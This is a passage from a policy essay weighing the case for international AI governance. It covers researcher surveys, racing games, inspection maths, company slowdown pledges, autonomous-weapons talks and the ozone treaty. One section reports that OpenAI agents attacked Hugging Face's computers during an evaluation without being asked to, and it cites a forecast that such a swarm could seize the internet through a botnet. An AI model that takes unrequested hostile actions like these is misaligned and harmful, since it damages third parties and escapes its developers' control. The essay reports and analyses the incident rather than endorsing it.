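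That credit should have limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, so his employees weren't defying him by signing. A slowdown that applied to every company could even suit one that wants to slow down but doesn't want to lose customers by doing so alone. SiliconANGLE calls the signatories researchers in its headline but "tech workers" in its text, a term that could include people in sales. Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, most of whom don't work on AI, so there is no sensible way to express the 1,134 signatures as a percentage.

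### People who didn't answer

The UCL survey is large enough that chance would rarely shift its percentages by more than about 1.5 points, far less than in the FutureScape survey. But its size does little to offset its low response rate. That rate, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 5,318 people finished it. The team analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4% of those it had invited.

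In the AI Impacts survey, about one in ten of the people invited replied, and 51% of those in the analysis gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. The true share among everyone invited would be about 5% if nobody else held that view, and about 95% if everybody else did. It is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but concluding that requires a reason to think that the people who replied resemble those who didn't, which a margin of error doesn't provide.

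*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports on AI Impacts' previous survey, from 2023, which had 2,778 participants. The researchers checked for nonresponse bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This offers some reassurance, but the check could only compare characteristics that the organisers knew for everyone on the list, which did not include opinions of the UN.

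Portfolio repeats AI Impacts' warning that its survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences and journals from which it drew its list of researchers. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. The company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed discussed self-improving AI regularly and mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics were more sceptical. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Their "firms" include many businesses that don't build frontier models, which may be why the two findings seem to conflict.

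The shortage of Chinese researchers is a bigger problem for a question about international agreements. Any serious deal on advanced AI would need China, yet only 8% of the UCL respondents who named a country worked there, and the questionnaire was available only in English. The Axios poll covered only people in the United States. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on the Chinese social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. If many Chinese researchers share that view, it would be harder to win support for a treaty aimed at superintelligence, but one person's impression of a social network is very weak evidence.

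### Wording and age

Small changes in a question can greatly change researchers' answers, even about their own field. When AI Impacts asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042. For a similar-sounding question, when every occupation will be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. This 56-year difference is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of a question about the UN, a subject most AI researchers presumably think about much less.

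Opinions also change quickly. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, then to 2042 in the next. Among the surveys in the table, only one, from 2019, directly measured researchers' trust in the UN. Since then AI has improved greatly and the UN has set up an AI panel and a dialogue, so that trust may have risen or fallen. Even the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026 used answers that were more than 18 months old.

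### Does knowing about AI mean knowing about institutions?

The case for an international body requires that the danger be serious and international, and that the body be able to reduce it without doing more harm. AI researchers have special knowledge of the danger, but most have no special knowledge of whether an international body could reduce it safely.

Technical and political questions overlap somewhat. Field and colleagues' interviewees used technical knowledge to explain why a red line is hard to define, and a diplomat drafting a treaty would need that knowledge. An AI researcher may also know better than a lawyer what an inspector could learn from looking at a model. But whether governments would keep a promise to stop and whether an agency would end up serving its most powerful members are political questions. Axios cautioned that the professors' views in its own poll may owe more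 to their understanding of technology than to expertise in politics or other fields.

Another reason for caution is the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's finding that researchers would like AI to reflect human values but pay little attention to social science. Evidence about how international organisations behave comes mainly from social science and history, so many of these researchers are probably answering from general impressions of the UN, as anyone else would.

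But researchers' opinions also matter because any international body that assesses or inspects AI systems would have to recruit people who understand them. A body that most researchers regard as useless or hostile would struggle to do that, even if they were wrong about it.

People who study international politics are more pessimistic. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expect by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expect AI governance to be fragmented. The experts thought binding rules were most likely to come from an agreement between the United States and China, which would leave out the UN and most of its members.

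These are forecasts, not preferences. An expert who wants a UN treaty could still predict that it won't happen, just as an AI researcher can support one without having asked whether it is achievable. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also asked how adopting a binding international treaty or framework would affect governance. More than 70% said that this would make governance more coherent, as would a serious accident. The answer about the treaty is close to a truism. Like the 2019 trust question, the treaty question assumes that the difficult part has already been done.

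The foreign policy experts were pessimistic about domestic institutions as well as international ones. Only 5% of them expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI, and those are the institutions that most of the American professors wanted to put in charge.

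## Why might national rules and company promises not be enough?

The foreign policy experts whom CFR surveyed doubted that domestic institutions would keep up with AI. That alone is no argument for international ones, which might do no better. The case for international governance needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do grave harm.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Rival states and companies put too little into safety when each acts alone.
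4. An international body could change that.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about 41%. That is enough to justify a modest precaution such as a shared reporting system. A power to stop research would do more damage if the argument were wrong, so justifying it takes a higher probability or higher stakes.

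### How much harm, and where it lands

Twenty-five academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and the late Daniel Kahneman, wrote in *Science* in May 2024 that unchecked AI could cause large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, as the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* reports. They were reasoning about systems that did not yet exist, but the debate now also includes a real incident. In July 2026, without anyone asking them to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

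Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the incident and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that current systems can do harm that nobody ordered, but much weaker evidence of how bad the harm could get, because the botnet is a forecast. The first premise is unproven but plausible enough to justify precautions.

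A botnet or an engineered virus would not stop at national borders. Thieves in one country could also steal a dangerous model built under strict rules in another. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably keep out organised cybercriminals.

Harms such as bias and job loss mostly stay within one country, where national law can deal with them, so the second premise applies to fairly few harms, mainly misuse and loss of control.

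### Why two sensible states might race

The third premise is about incentives, and a simple game shows how they could go wrong. Two states each choose either to be careful, holding back an AI system until it passes safety tests, or to race. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real payoffs. Each cell gives state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| | B is careful | B races |
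|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B is careful, state A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for racing. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither state is reckless or hostile. A promise alone doesn't prevent it, because each state gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

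The behaviour of AI companies only partly fits the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. A careful company in a prisoner's dilemma would have the same complaint. But in a strict prisoner's dilemma neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have slowed down, whereas OpenAI did pause, and in November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

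Amodei argues that companies also compete to look responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward. This competition may well work for precautions that take a few weeks or some computing power, but it would be surprising if it led a company to adopt a precaution that made it lose its place among the leading companies.

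The payoff of 3 for mutual care may also be too high. Slowing down delays any good AI would do, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. If mutual care is worth less than 2 to each state, both are right to race and there is no problem for an international body to fix.

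### What an inspector would change

Suppose that an international body's inspectors catch a racing state with probability *p*, and that being caught lowers the state's payoff by *F*. A state that races against a careful rival then expects 4 − *pF*. Care is stable, meaning that neither state gains by abandoning it alone, when 3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, or *pF* ≥ 1. If *F* is 2, inspectors must catch at least half of the states that race (*p* ≥ 0.5). If *F* is 5, catching one in five is enough. If *F* is only 0.8, care isn't stable even if inspectors catch every state that races.

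If inspectors sometimes punish careful states by mistake, they have to catch more cheats. When a careful state is wrongly punished with probability *e*, its payoff falls to 3 − *eF*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *e*)*F* ≥ 1. If *F* is 2 and inspectors wrongly punish a careful state one time in ten, they have to catch at least 60% of cheats. How close real inspectors could get to such rates is largely a technical question.

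The size of the prize matters just as much. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises a view common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence wins. If a bigger prize raises the racer's 4 to 10, the condition becomes *pF* ≥ 7, so a penalty of 2 is too small to deter racing even if inspectors catch everyone. An outright winner might also be strong enough to ignore the penalty. Governments that believe the winner takes all are therefore very hard to hold to an agreement, even if they are wrong about the prize.

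This makes the fourth premise more precise. An international body can affect the race only by raising *p*, raising *F* or making racing look less attractive.

### When racing would ruin the racer too

In the game so far, a state does better by racing. But a state that loses control of its own system would presumably suffer some of the first damage. Suppose instead that a racing state gets 1, whatever its rival does. A careful state with a racing rival gets 0, because it shares in the disaster but had no chance at the prize. Two careful states still get 3 each.

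Racing gets A 1 whatever B does, while being careful gets A 3 if B is careful and 0 if B races. Each state now does best by doing what the other does. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*, being careful is worth 3*q* to A on average, so A should be careful if *q* is at least one third. Neither state needs inspections or penalties to choose care, as long as each thinks the other is likely enough to be careful.

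However, both states have to know that they are playing this game. If B's leaders still think racing gets them a 4, they will race, and if A suspects that they think this, it will race too. Information may help more here than punishment. A scientific panel could have scientists from both countries run the same tests on a dangerous model and sign the same report. Each government would then learn about the danger and know that its rival had learned about it too.

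If racing is so ruinous that a state does better to hold back even when its rival races, a state that understands the danger will hold back without a treaty. This possibility weakens the case for international governance. The third premise is therefore strongest for harms that fall mostly on other people, or that each racer expects to survive.

### People who bear the risk but have no say

Another argument is about legitimacy, and it would apply even if the leading states stopped racing each other. A few American companies make many of the decisions about how much risk to take with advanced AI. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, but a virus engineered with AI's help could kill people anywhere. The UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

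The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, raised this objection to Amodei's plan, which starts with coordination among democracies. The institute wants the General Assembly to begin a process on verifying frontier AI, with the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks central to setting testing standards. It also wants a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition to have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

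People seem entitled to some say over a risk that others impose on them, but it's less clear that the UN gives them one. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion, and many of the governments that vote there don't let their own citizens choose them. States without AI companies can also vote for restrictions that barely affect them. The legitimacy argument therefore supports giving everyone a say more strongly than it supports letting a majority of states control training runs.

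The other argument is that an international body could share AI's benefits with poorer countries. This would be fairer, since these countries would otherwise bear the risks of a technology whose profits go elsewhere. It would also give them a reason to accept safeguards. The agency in Belfield's plan would spread research and access as well as monitor safeguards, and in the game the threat of losing access to advanced chips would be part of *F*.

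Since that threat works best on countries without chips of their own, benefit-sharing does more to keep new countries from joining the race than to restrain those already in it. Without it, a country with cheap electricity might invite in a developer that wanted to escape the rules elsewhere. But sharing the technology also spreads the means to misuse it. An agency could reduce this danger by letting countries use a model through a monitored online service without giving them the model itself.

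### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this reasoning. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that such technologies change the world over decades, because businesses and public services are slow to reorganise around them, so society has time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

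One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. They think trying to stop AI models from writing such emails would be hopeless, because a persuasive email looks innocent when the model writes it. Spam filters and browser warnings catch the emails later, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI to a few licensed developers would make society more fragile, because a failure at one developer would affect everybody. They add that enforcing the restriction would require intrusive powers.

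They are probably right about phishing and most other harms that stay within one country. Their approach also avoids the race between countries almost completely, since a country that patches its hospitals' computers is safer whatever its rivals do. But resilience works best against harms that arrive gradually and leave time to recover. Missing one case in a thousand is good for an email filter, but the same failure rate in a defence against engineered pandemics could lead to a catastrophe, depending on how many people try to cause one.

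The Hugging Face attack also counts against the argument from slow adoption. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation, before any business had reorganised itself around them. The attack doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast, which is mostly about how quickly people will put AI to use, but it suggests that some dangers depend on what a system can do when its developer is using it.

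Even if AI is a "normal" technology, whether it needs an international body is still an open question. Aviation is a normal technology, and it has an international body, ICAO. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against licences and bans. They favour collecting better evidence about AI's failures and risks, which countries could do jointly.

### Laws in the countries that host the developers

If only a few countries have frontier developers, their own laws might be enough. Belfield expects the largest training runs to be too expensive for almost every company, so regulators would need to watch only five to ten. A government could stop a company that broke the rules from accumulating the necessary chips. Belfield admits that this depends on progress continuing to require huge amounts of compute. Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken his case.

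The 25 academics in *Science* also addressed most of their advice to governments, and recommended steps that don't need the UN. They wanted well-funded national regulators, and noted that the American AI Safety Institute had a yearly budget of $10 million while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and even halt it.

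National law can end a race between companies in the same country. If every American developer has to run the same tests, none of them loses customers to another by running them. But the race then moves from companies to states, and the legislators who write the law face the payoffs in the table themselves. If they think China will race, strict rules look to them like choosing the payoff of 1.

The Substack essay *America First* argues that the United States could perhaps slow down alone because China is too far behind to matter. It claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model. The need for a global agreement rests on the fear that China would overtake the United States. That fear may be exaggerated if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American models, because slower American progress would slow them down as well.

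This seems right for modest delays. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. But it can't keep delaying indefinitely, and it may not know how large its lead is. People in other countries would also have to rely on American voters and officials to keep choosing caution.

Another worry is that governments may act too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. This slowness is an argument against relying on national laws, but also against relying on a treaty, which requires many governments to agree.

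### A deal between two capitals

The United States and China could also make an agreement between just the two of them. With two parties, there are fewer vetoes and fewer secrets to share. Game theory gives this option some support. Suppose each state chooses every year between care and racing, and if one cheats, the other races every year from then on. The cheat gains 1 this year but loses 1 in every later year, when it gets 2 instead of 3. If there is always at least an even chance that the game will continue for another year, neither state can expect to gain by cheating, so the two can police each other without an international body.

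That result depends on each state noticing when the other cheats, and on there being a next year in which to retaliate. A state that expects to win for good by cheating once has no reason to fear retaliation. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, partly because the leaders can shape the rules for these systems. Someone who believes that sees falling behind as a very heavy loss, and Chinese officials may likewise believe that China must lead.

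According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would first keep advanced chips from China and widen the American lead over three to five years, to give both sides room to negotiate limits later. The first agreements would be narrow, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself might follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

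A larger lead would give American developers time to be careful, but it would also give China a strong reason to race during those three to five years, since China would expect to negotiate from a weaker position afterward. Starting with narrow agreements seems better. Neither government gains much from helping amateurs make biological weapons, so a ban on that is closer to the game of shared belief than to the prisoner's dilemma.

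A two-country deal could still include an international body. If each side accused the other of cheating, a neutral inspector could be more believable than either side's spies. Other countries would also matter, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies are essential to the chip supply and developers could move abroad. These are reasons to add a specialised agency or a few allies, but they don't require involving all 193 UN members.

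### What the companies have promised

The companies might also agree among themselves to slow down. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), doubts that this is as hard as people suppose. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all call AI a huge risk while running the companies in the race, and she asks what exactly stops four people from talking to one another.

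Five months later, some of them did. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

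Outside evaluators could raise *p*, since they would see what happens inside a company every day, but they would not raise *F* if the company could throw them out. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks admit supervisors only because governments make them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply to join them. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

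The early record partly supports Karpf. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent but reported that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company that is reluctant to be evaluated will withhold more than a well-meaning one that invited the evaluators.

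By November Amodei was asking for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. Meanwhile Anthropic introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is short, but an outsider could check it and a legislature could copy it. But Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

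American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They claim the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that some safety talks between companies would need a narrow exemption from competition law. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and his policy chief then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew they were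 coordinating, and Altman's as proof of intent.

These are only allegations, and the plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. But the complaint partly answers Grace's question, because it shows that four people who talk about slowing down together can be sued. The plaintiffs stress that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to act. An American law could provide an exemption or an order, but Chinese developers would still be free to continue.

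## Would international bodies be too weak, or too powerful?

To succeed where national laws fall short, an international body would have to hold the United States and China to the same rules. Many critics, including Robin Hanson and Michael Bukatin in the FutureScape survey, doubt that any body could do this. Other critics fear that a body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would itself be a danger to the world.

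Almost any power that would make an international body less weak would also make the objection that it is too powerful more serious. But both objections can be true of the same body, since it might be unable to stop the United States or China but able to stop Kenya.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's talks on lethal autonomous weapons are a good test of whether international bodies are too weak. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Not all of these weapons use AI, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

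States hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that the consensus rule was clearly important to states when they chose this forum, because the General Assembly decides by majority. At least some states therefore chose the weaker process deliberately.

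*Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), begins in 2013, when a report by the UN investigator Christof Heyns led parties to the CCW to schedule a meeting. They met for four days in May 2014, with a mandate only to discuss questions about the technology, according to UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. After two more informal meetings, they created a formal group of government experts in 2016.

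The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. In 2021 it met for 20 days but adopted no substantive report. The timeline lists 62 days of meetings between 2017 and 2023. By the end, the experts had converged on the view that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, which already applied to every weapon.

Russia, the United States and others resisted going further at a review conference in December 2021, Stern reported in *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, warned that technical progress could overtake the discussions.

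The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A month earlier, 163 states at the UN General Assembly had voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. But the Geneva conference needed consensus, and on the first day Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups.

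Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

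The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The wording of the experts' mandate is less encouraging, because it has changed little in five years. The 2021 conference told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and the 2026 conference told them to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

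Russia was one of several obstacles. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a Guardian report, also names South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* said that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a way to reach consensus. So a conference without Russia would probably have agreed on something stronger, though perhaps not on a strict treaty.

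The forum adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, contrary to Antena 3's claim that it has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. In 1995 it banned blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them. Consensus can work only when no powerful state wants the weapon very much, but the leading military powers want autonomous weapons. Many governments probably want advanced AI more, since it promises economic as well as military gains.

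States can also negotiate outside a deadlocked forum, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A mine treaty can still remove many mines without the great powers, but a treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters. The United States has about three quarters of that performance and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

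### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the usual counterexample to the claim that international bodies are always too weak. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974. In March 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research but set no limits on the chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989.

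The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a near-total phase-out by 1996. Every UN member has now joined, and the parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls.

Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal treaty, as long as the talks on autonomous weapons have lasted. Counting only the two years from Vienna to Montreal makes the international response look faster than it was. International action was quick only after the evidence became dramatic and the main producers had something to gain.

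DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. American officials also calculated that the value of avoided skin cancers would cover the cost of the cuts even if the United States acted alone, so the most important state did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

The protocol's rules gave other countries reasons to follow. Article 4 bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their conversion to other chemicals. A single country also can't block a faster phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already covers. If the parties can't agree on one, a two-thirds majority can impose it on all of them without new ratification.

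Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers. Belfield says that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. But the ozone negotiators asked companies to replace one product with another. A developer that can't train its next model has nothing comparable to sell, unless safer models turn out to be nearly as useful and profitable. Scientists could also measure the danger from CFCs in the atmosphere, but nobody can detect a training run by sampling the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose in the 2010s, air samples helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China.

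The ozone case shows that an international agreement can bind nearly every country, but the ozone agreement succeeded under unusually good conditions. Its trade rule is probably the part that would transfer best to AI, because it doesn't depend on how seriously states take the danger.

### Refusing to trade with countries that stay out

Robert Trager and colleagues built their certification plan for AI, which borrows from aviation, around such a rule. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) they propose an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and other territories with their own laws. It would work roughly like this:

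1. Member states agree on minimum standards for how a government must oversee AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each jurisdiction meets them.
3. Members ban imports of goods that have AI from an uncertified jurisdiction anywhere in their supply chains.
4. Members can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions.
5. The organisation can make both trade rules a condition of certification, so that a member that keeps trading with an outsider risks its own certificate.

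The last step matters because every member would be tempted to leave the boycotting to others. It also means that the organisation needs no police or army, because thousands of existing customs offices would enforce its decision.

Whether a country joins depends on who has already joined. Suppose a country would lose 10 if all its foreign customers refused its products, and meeting the standards would cost it 3. If members buy a share *s* of its exports, staying out costs it 10*s*, so it should join once *s* exceeds 0.3. The first few members therefore put little pressure on other countries. Once a couple of large markets have joined, many countries pass their thresholds in quick succession, and each new member adds to the pressure on the rest.

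This kind of pressure appears to change laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, listed 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001. Banks elsewhere became wary of dealing with them. By October 2006 all 23 had changed enough for the task force to remove them from the list, although few were members of the task force. But money laundering continues in many places with good laws against it. A certificate for AI would have the same weakness if inspectors mainly checked a country's written rules.

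The plan would be harder to apply to AI than to air travel or banking. A customs officer can see that a plane has landed, but can't tell from a shipment of shoes whether the company used an uncertified model to design them. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

The biggest problem with market enforcement is that it works poorly against large economies. A small exporter can't afford to lose the American market, but few countries could afford to boycott the United States, and China has a large market of its own. If the two refused each other's standards, they would probably form two trading blocs with separate certificates. Market enforcement is therefore quite a bad way to get the leading states to agree, though it is good at spreading their agreement to everyone else. Hatz reports a related criticism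 from other researchers that arrangements run by a club of technologically advanced states can deepen global inequality.

### Who would do the checking?

A certifying body needs people who can tell effective oversight from mere paperwork. Those people are scarce, and AI companies can outbid any public agency for them. The Montreal Protocol faced a milder version of this problem. Engineers at chemical and refrigeration companies knew the most about possible replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, and the protocol's technical panels recruited many of them.

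Borrowing experts from industry solves the staffing problem but makes it more likely that the companies a body is supposed to regulate will gain control of it, which is known as capture. The damage was limited in the ozone case because some companies wanted the old chemicals gone and could contradict those that didn't. AI companies may all prefer weak rules on the same point, such as what outsiders are allowed to see.

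States can also capture an international body. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were shaping standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Poorer countries often adopt the agency's standards because they can't afford to write their own. The companies didn't need to break any rules to gain this influence, since they sent proposals and staff to meetings and other countries mostly didn't.

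More staff and a larger budget would help an international body act faster and know more, and a trade penalty would help it enforce its rules. But these changes would also expose it to the objection that it is too powerful.

### A body that could stop everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for very strong global powers in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but the urn may contain one, and people cannot put a ball back.

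Bostrom's clearest example is a world in which nuclear weapons were easy to make from materials as common as glass, metal and a source of electricity. Cities would survive only if nobody who had the materials wanted to destroy one. If one person in a million did, that would be 8,000 people out of eight billion, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that their citizens plan in secret, the world can't reliably solve its hardest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy everything. Preventive policing would address the danger from individuals, and effective global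 governance the danger from states.

To catch all 8,000, the police would have to watch nearly everybody. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck while software looks for signs of forbidden work. He argues that a vulnerable world might need such a system, but he doesn't recommend building it, and he accepts that it could work just as well for a tyrant.

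Bostrom's argument applies to AI only if dangerous AI becomes easy to make. For now, only a few companies can afford to make it, and watching them is much less intrusive than watching everybody. But Gomes cites a Stanford University estimate that the cost of AI hardware falls by about 30% a year. At that rate alone, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in ten years, and better algorithms would lower the price further. An agency with a fixed list of forbidden capabilities would then have to watch far more people, or accept that it could no longer enforce the list. This is a good reason to worry about a modest agency that begins by inspecting a few data centres.

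The economist Bryan Caplan worries about what happens once such powers exist. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. One reason is that less extreme leaders followed Stalin and Mao. Another is that people in the Soviet bloc could see that people in other countries were freer and richer, and Soviet bloc leaders had to compete with those countries.

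Under a world government, nobody could flee to a better country, point to one as an example, or receive help from one. Technology might also solve the problem of succession, by extending leaders' lives or helping them choose loyal successors. Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His guess was 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and 25% if it falls to one.

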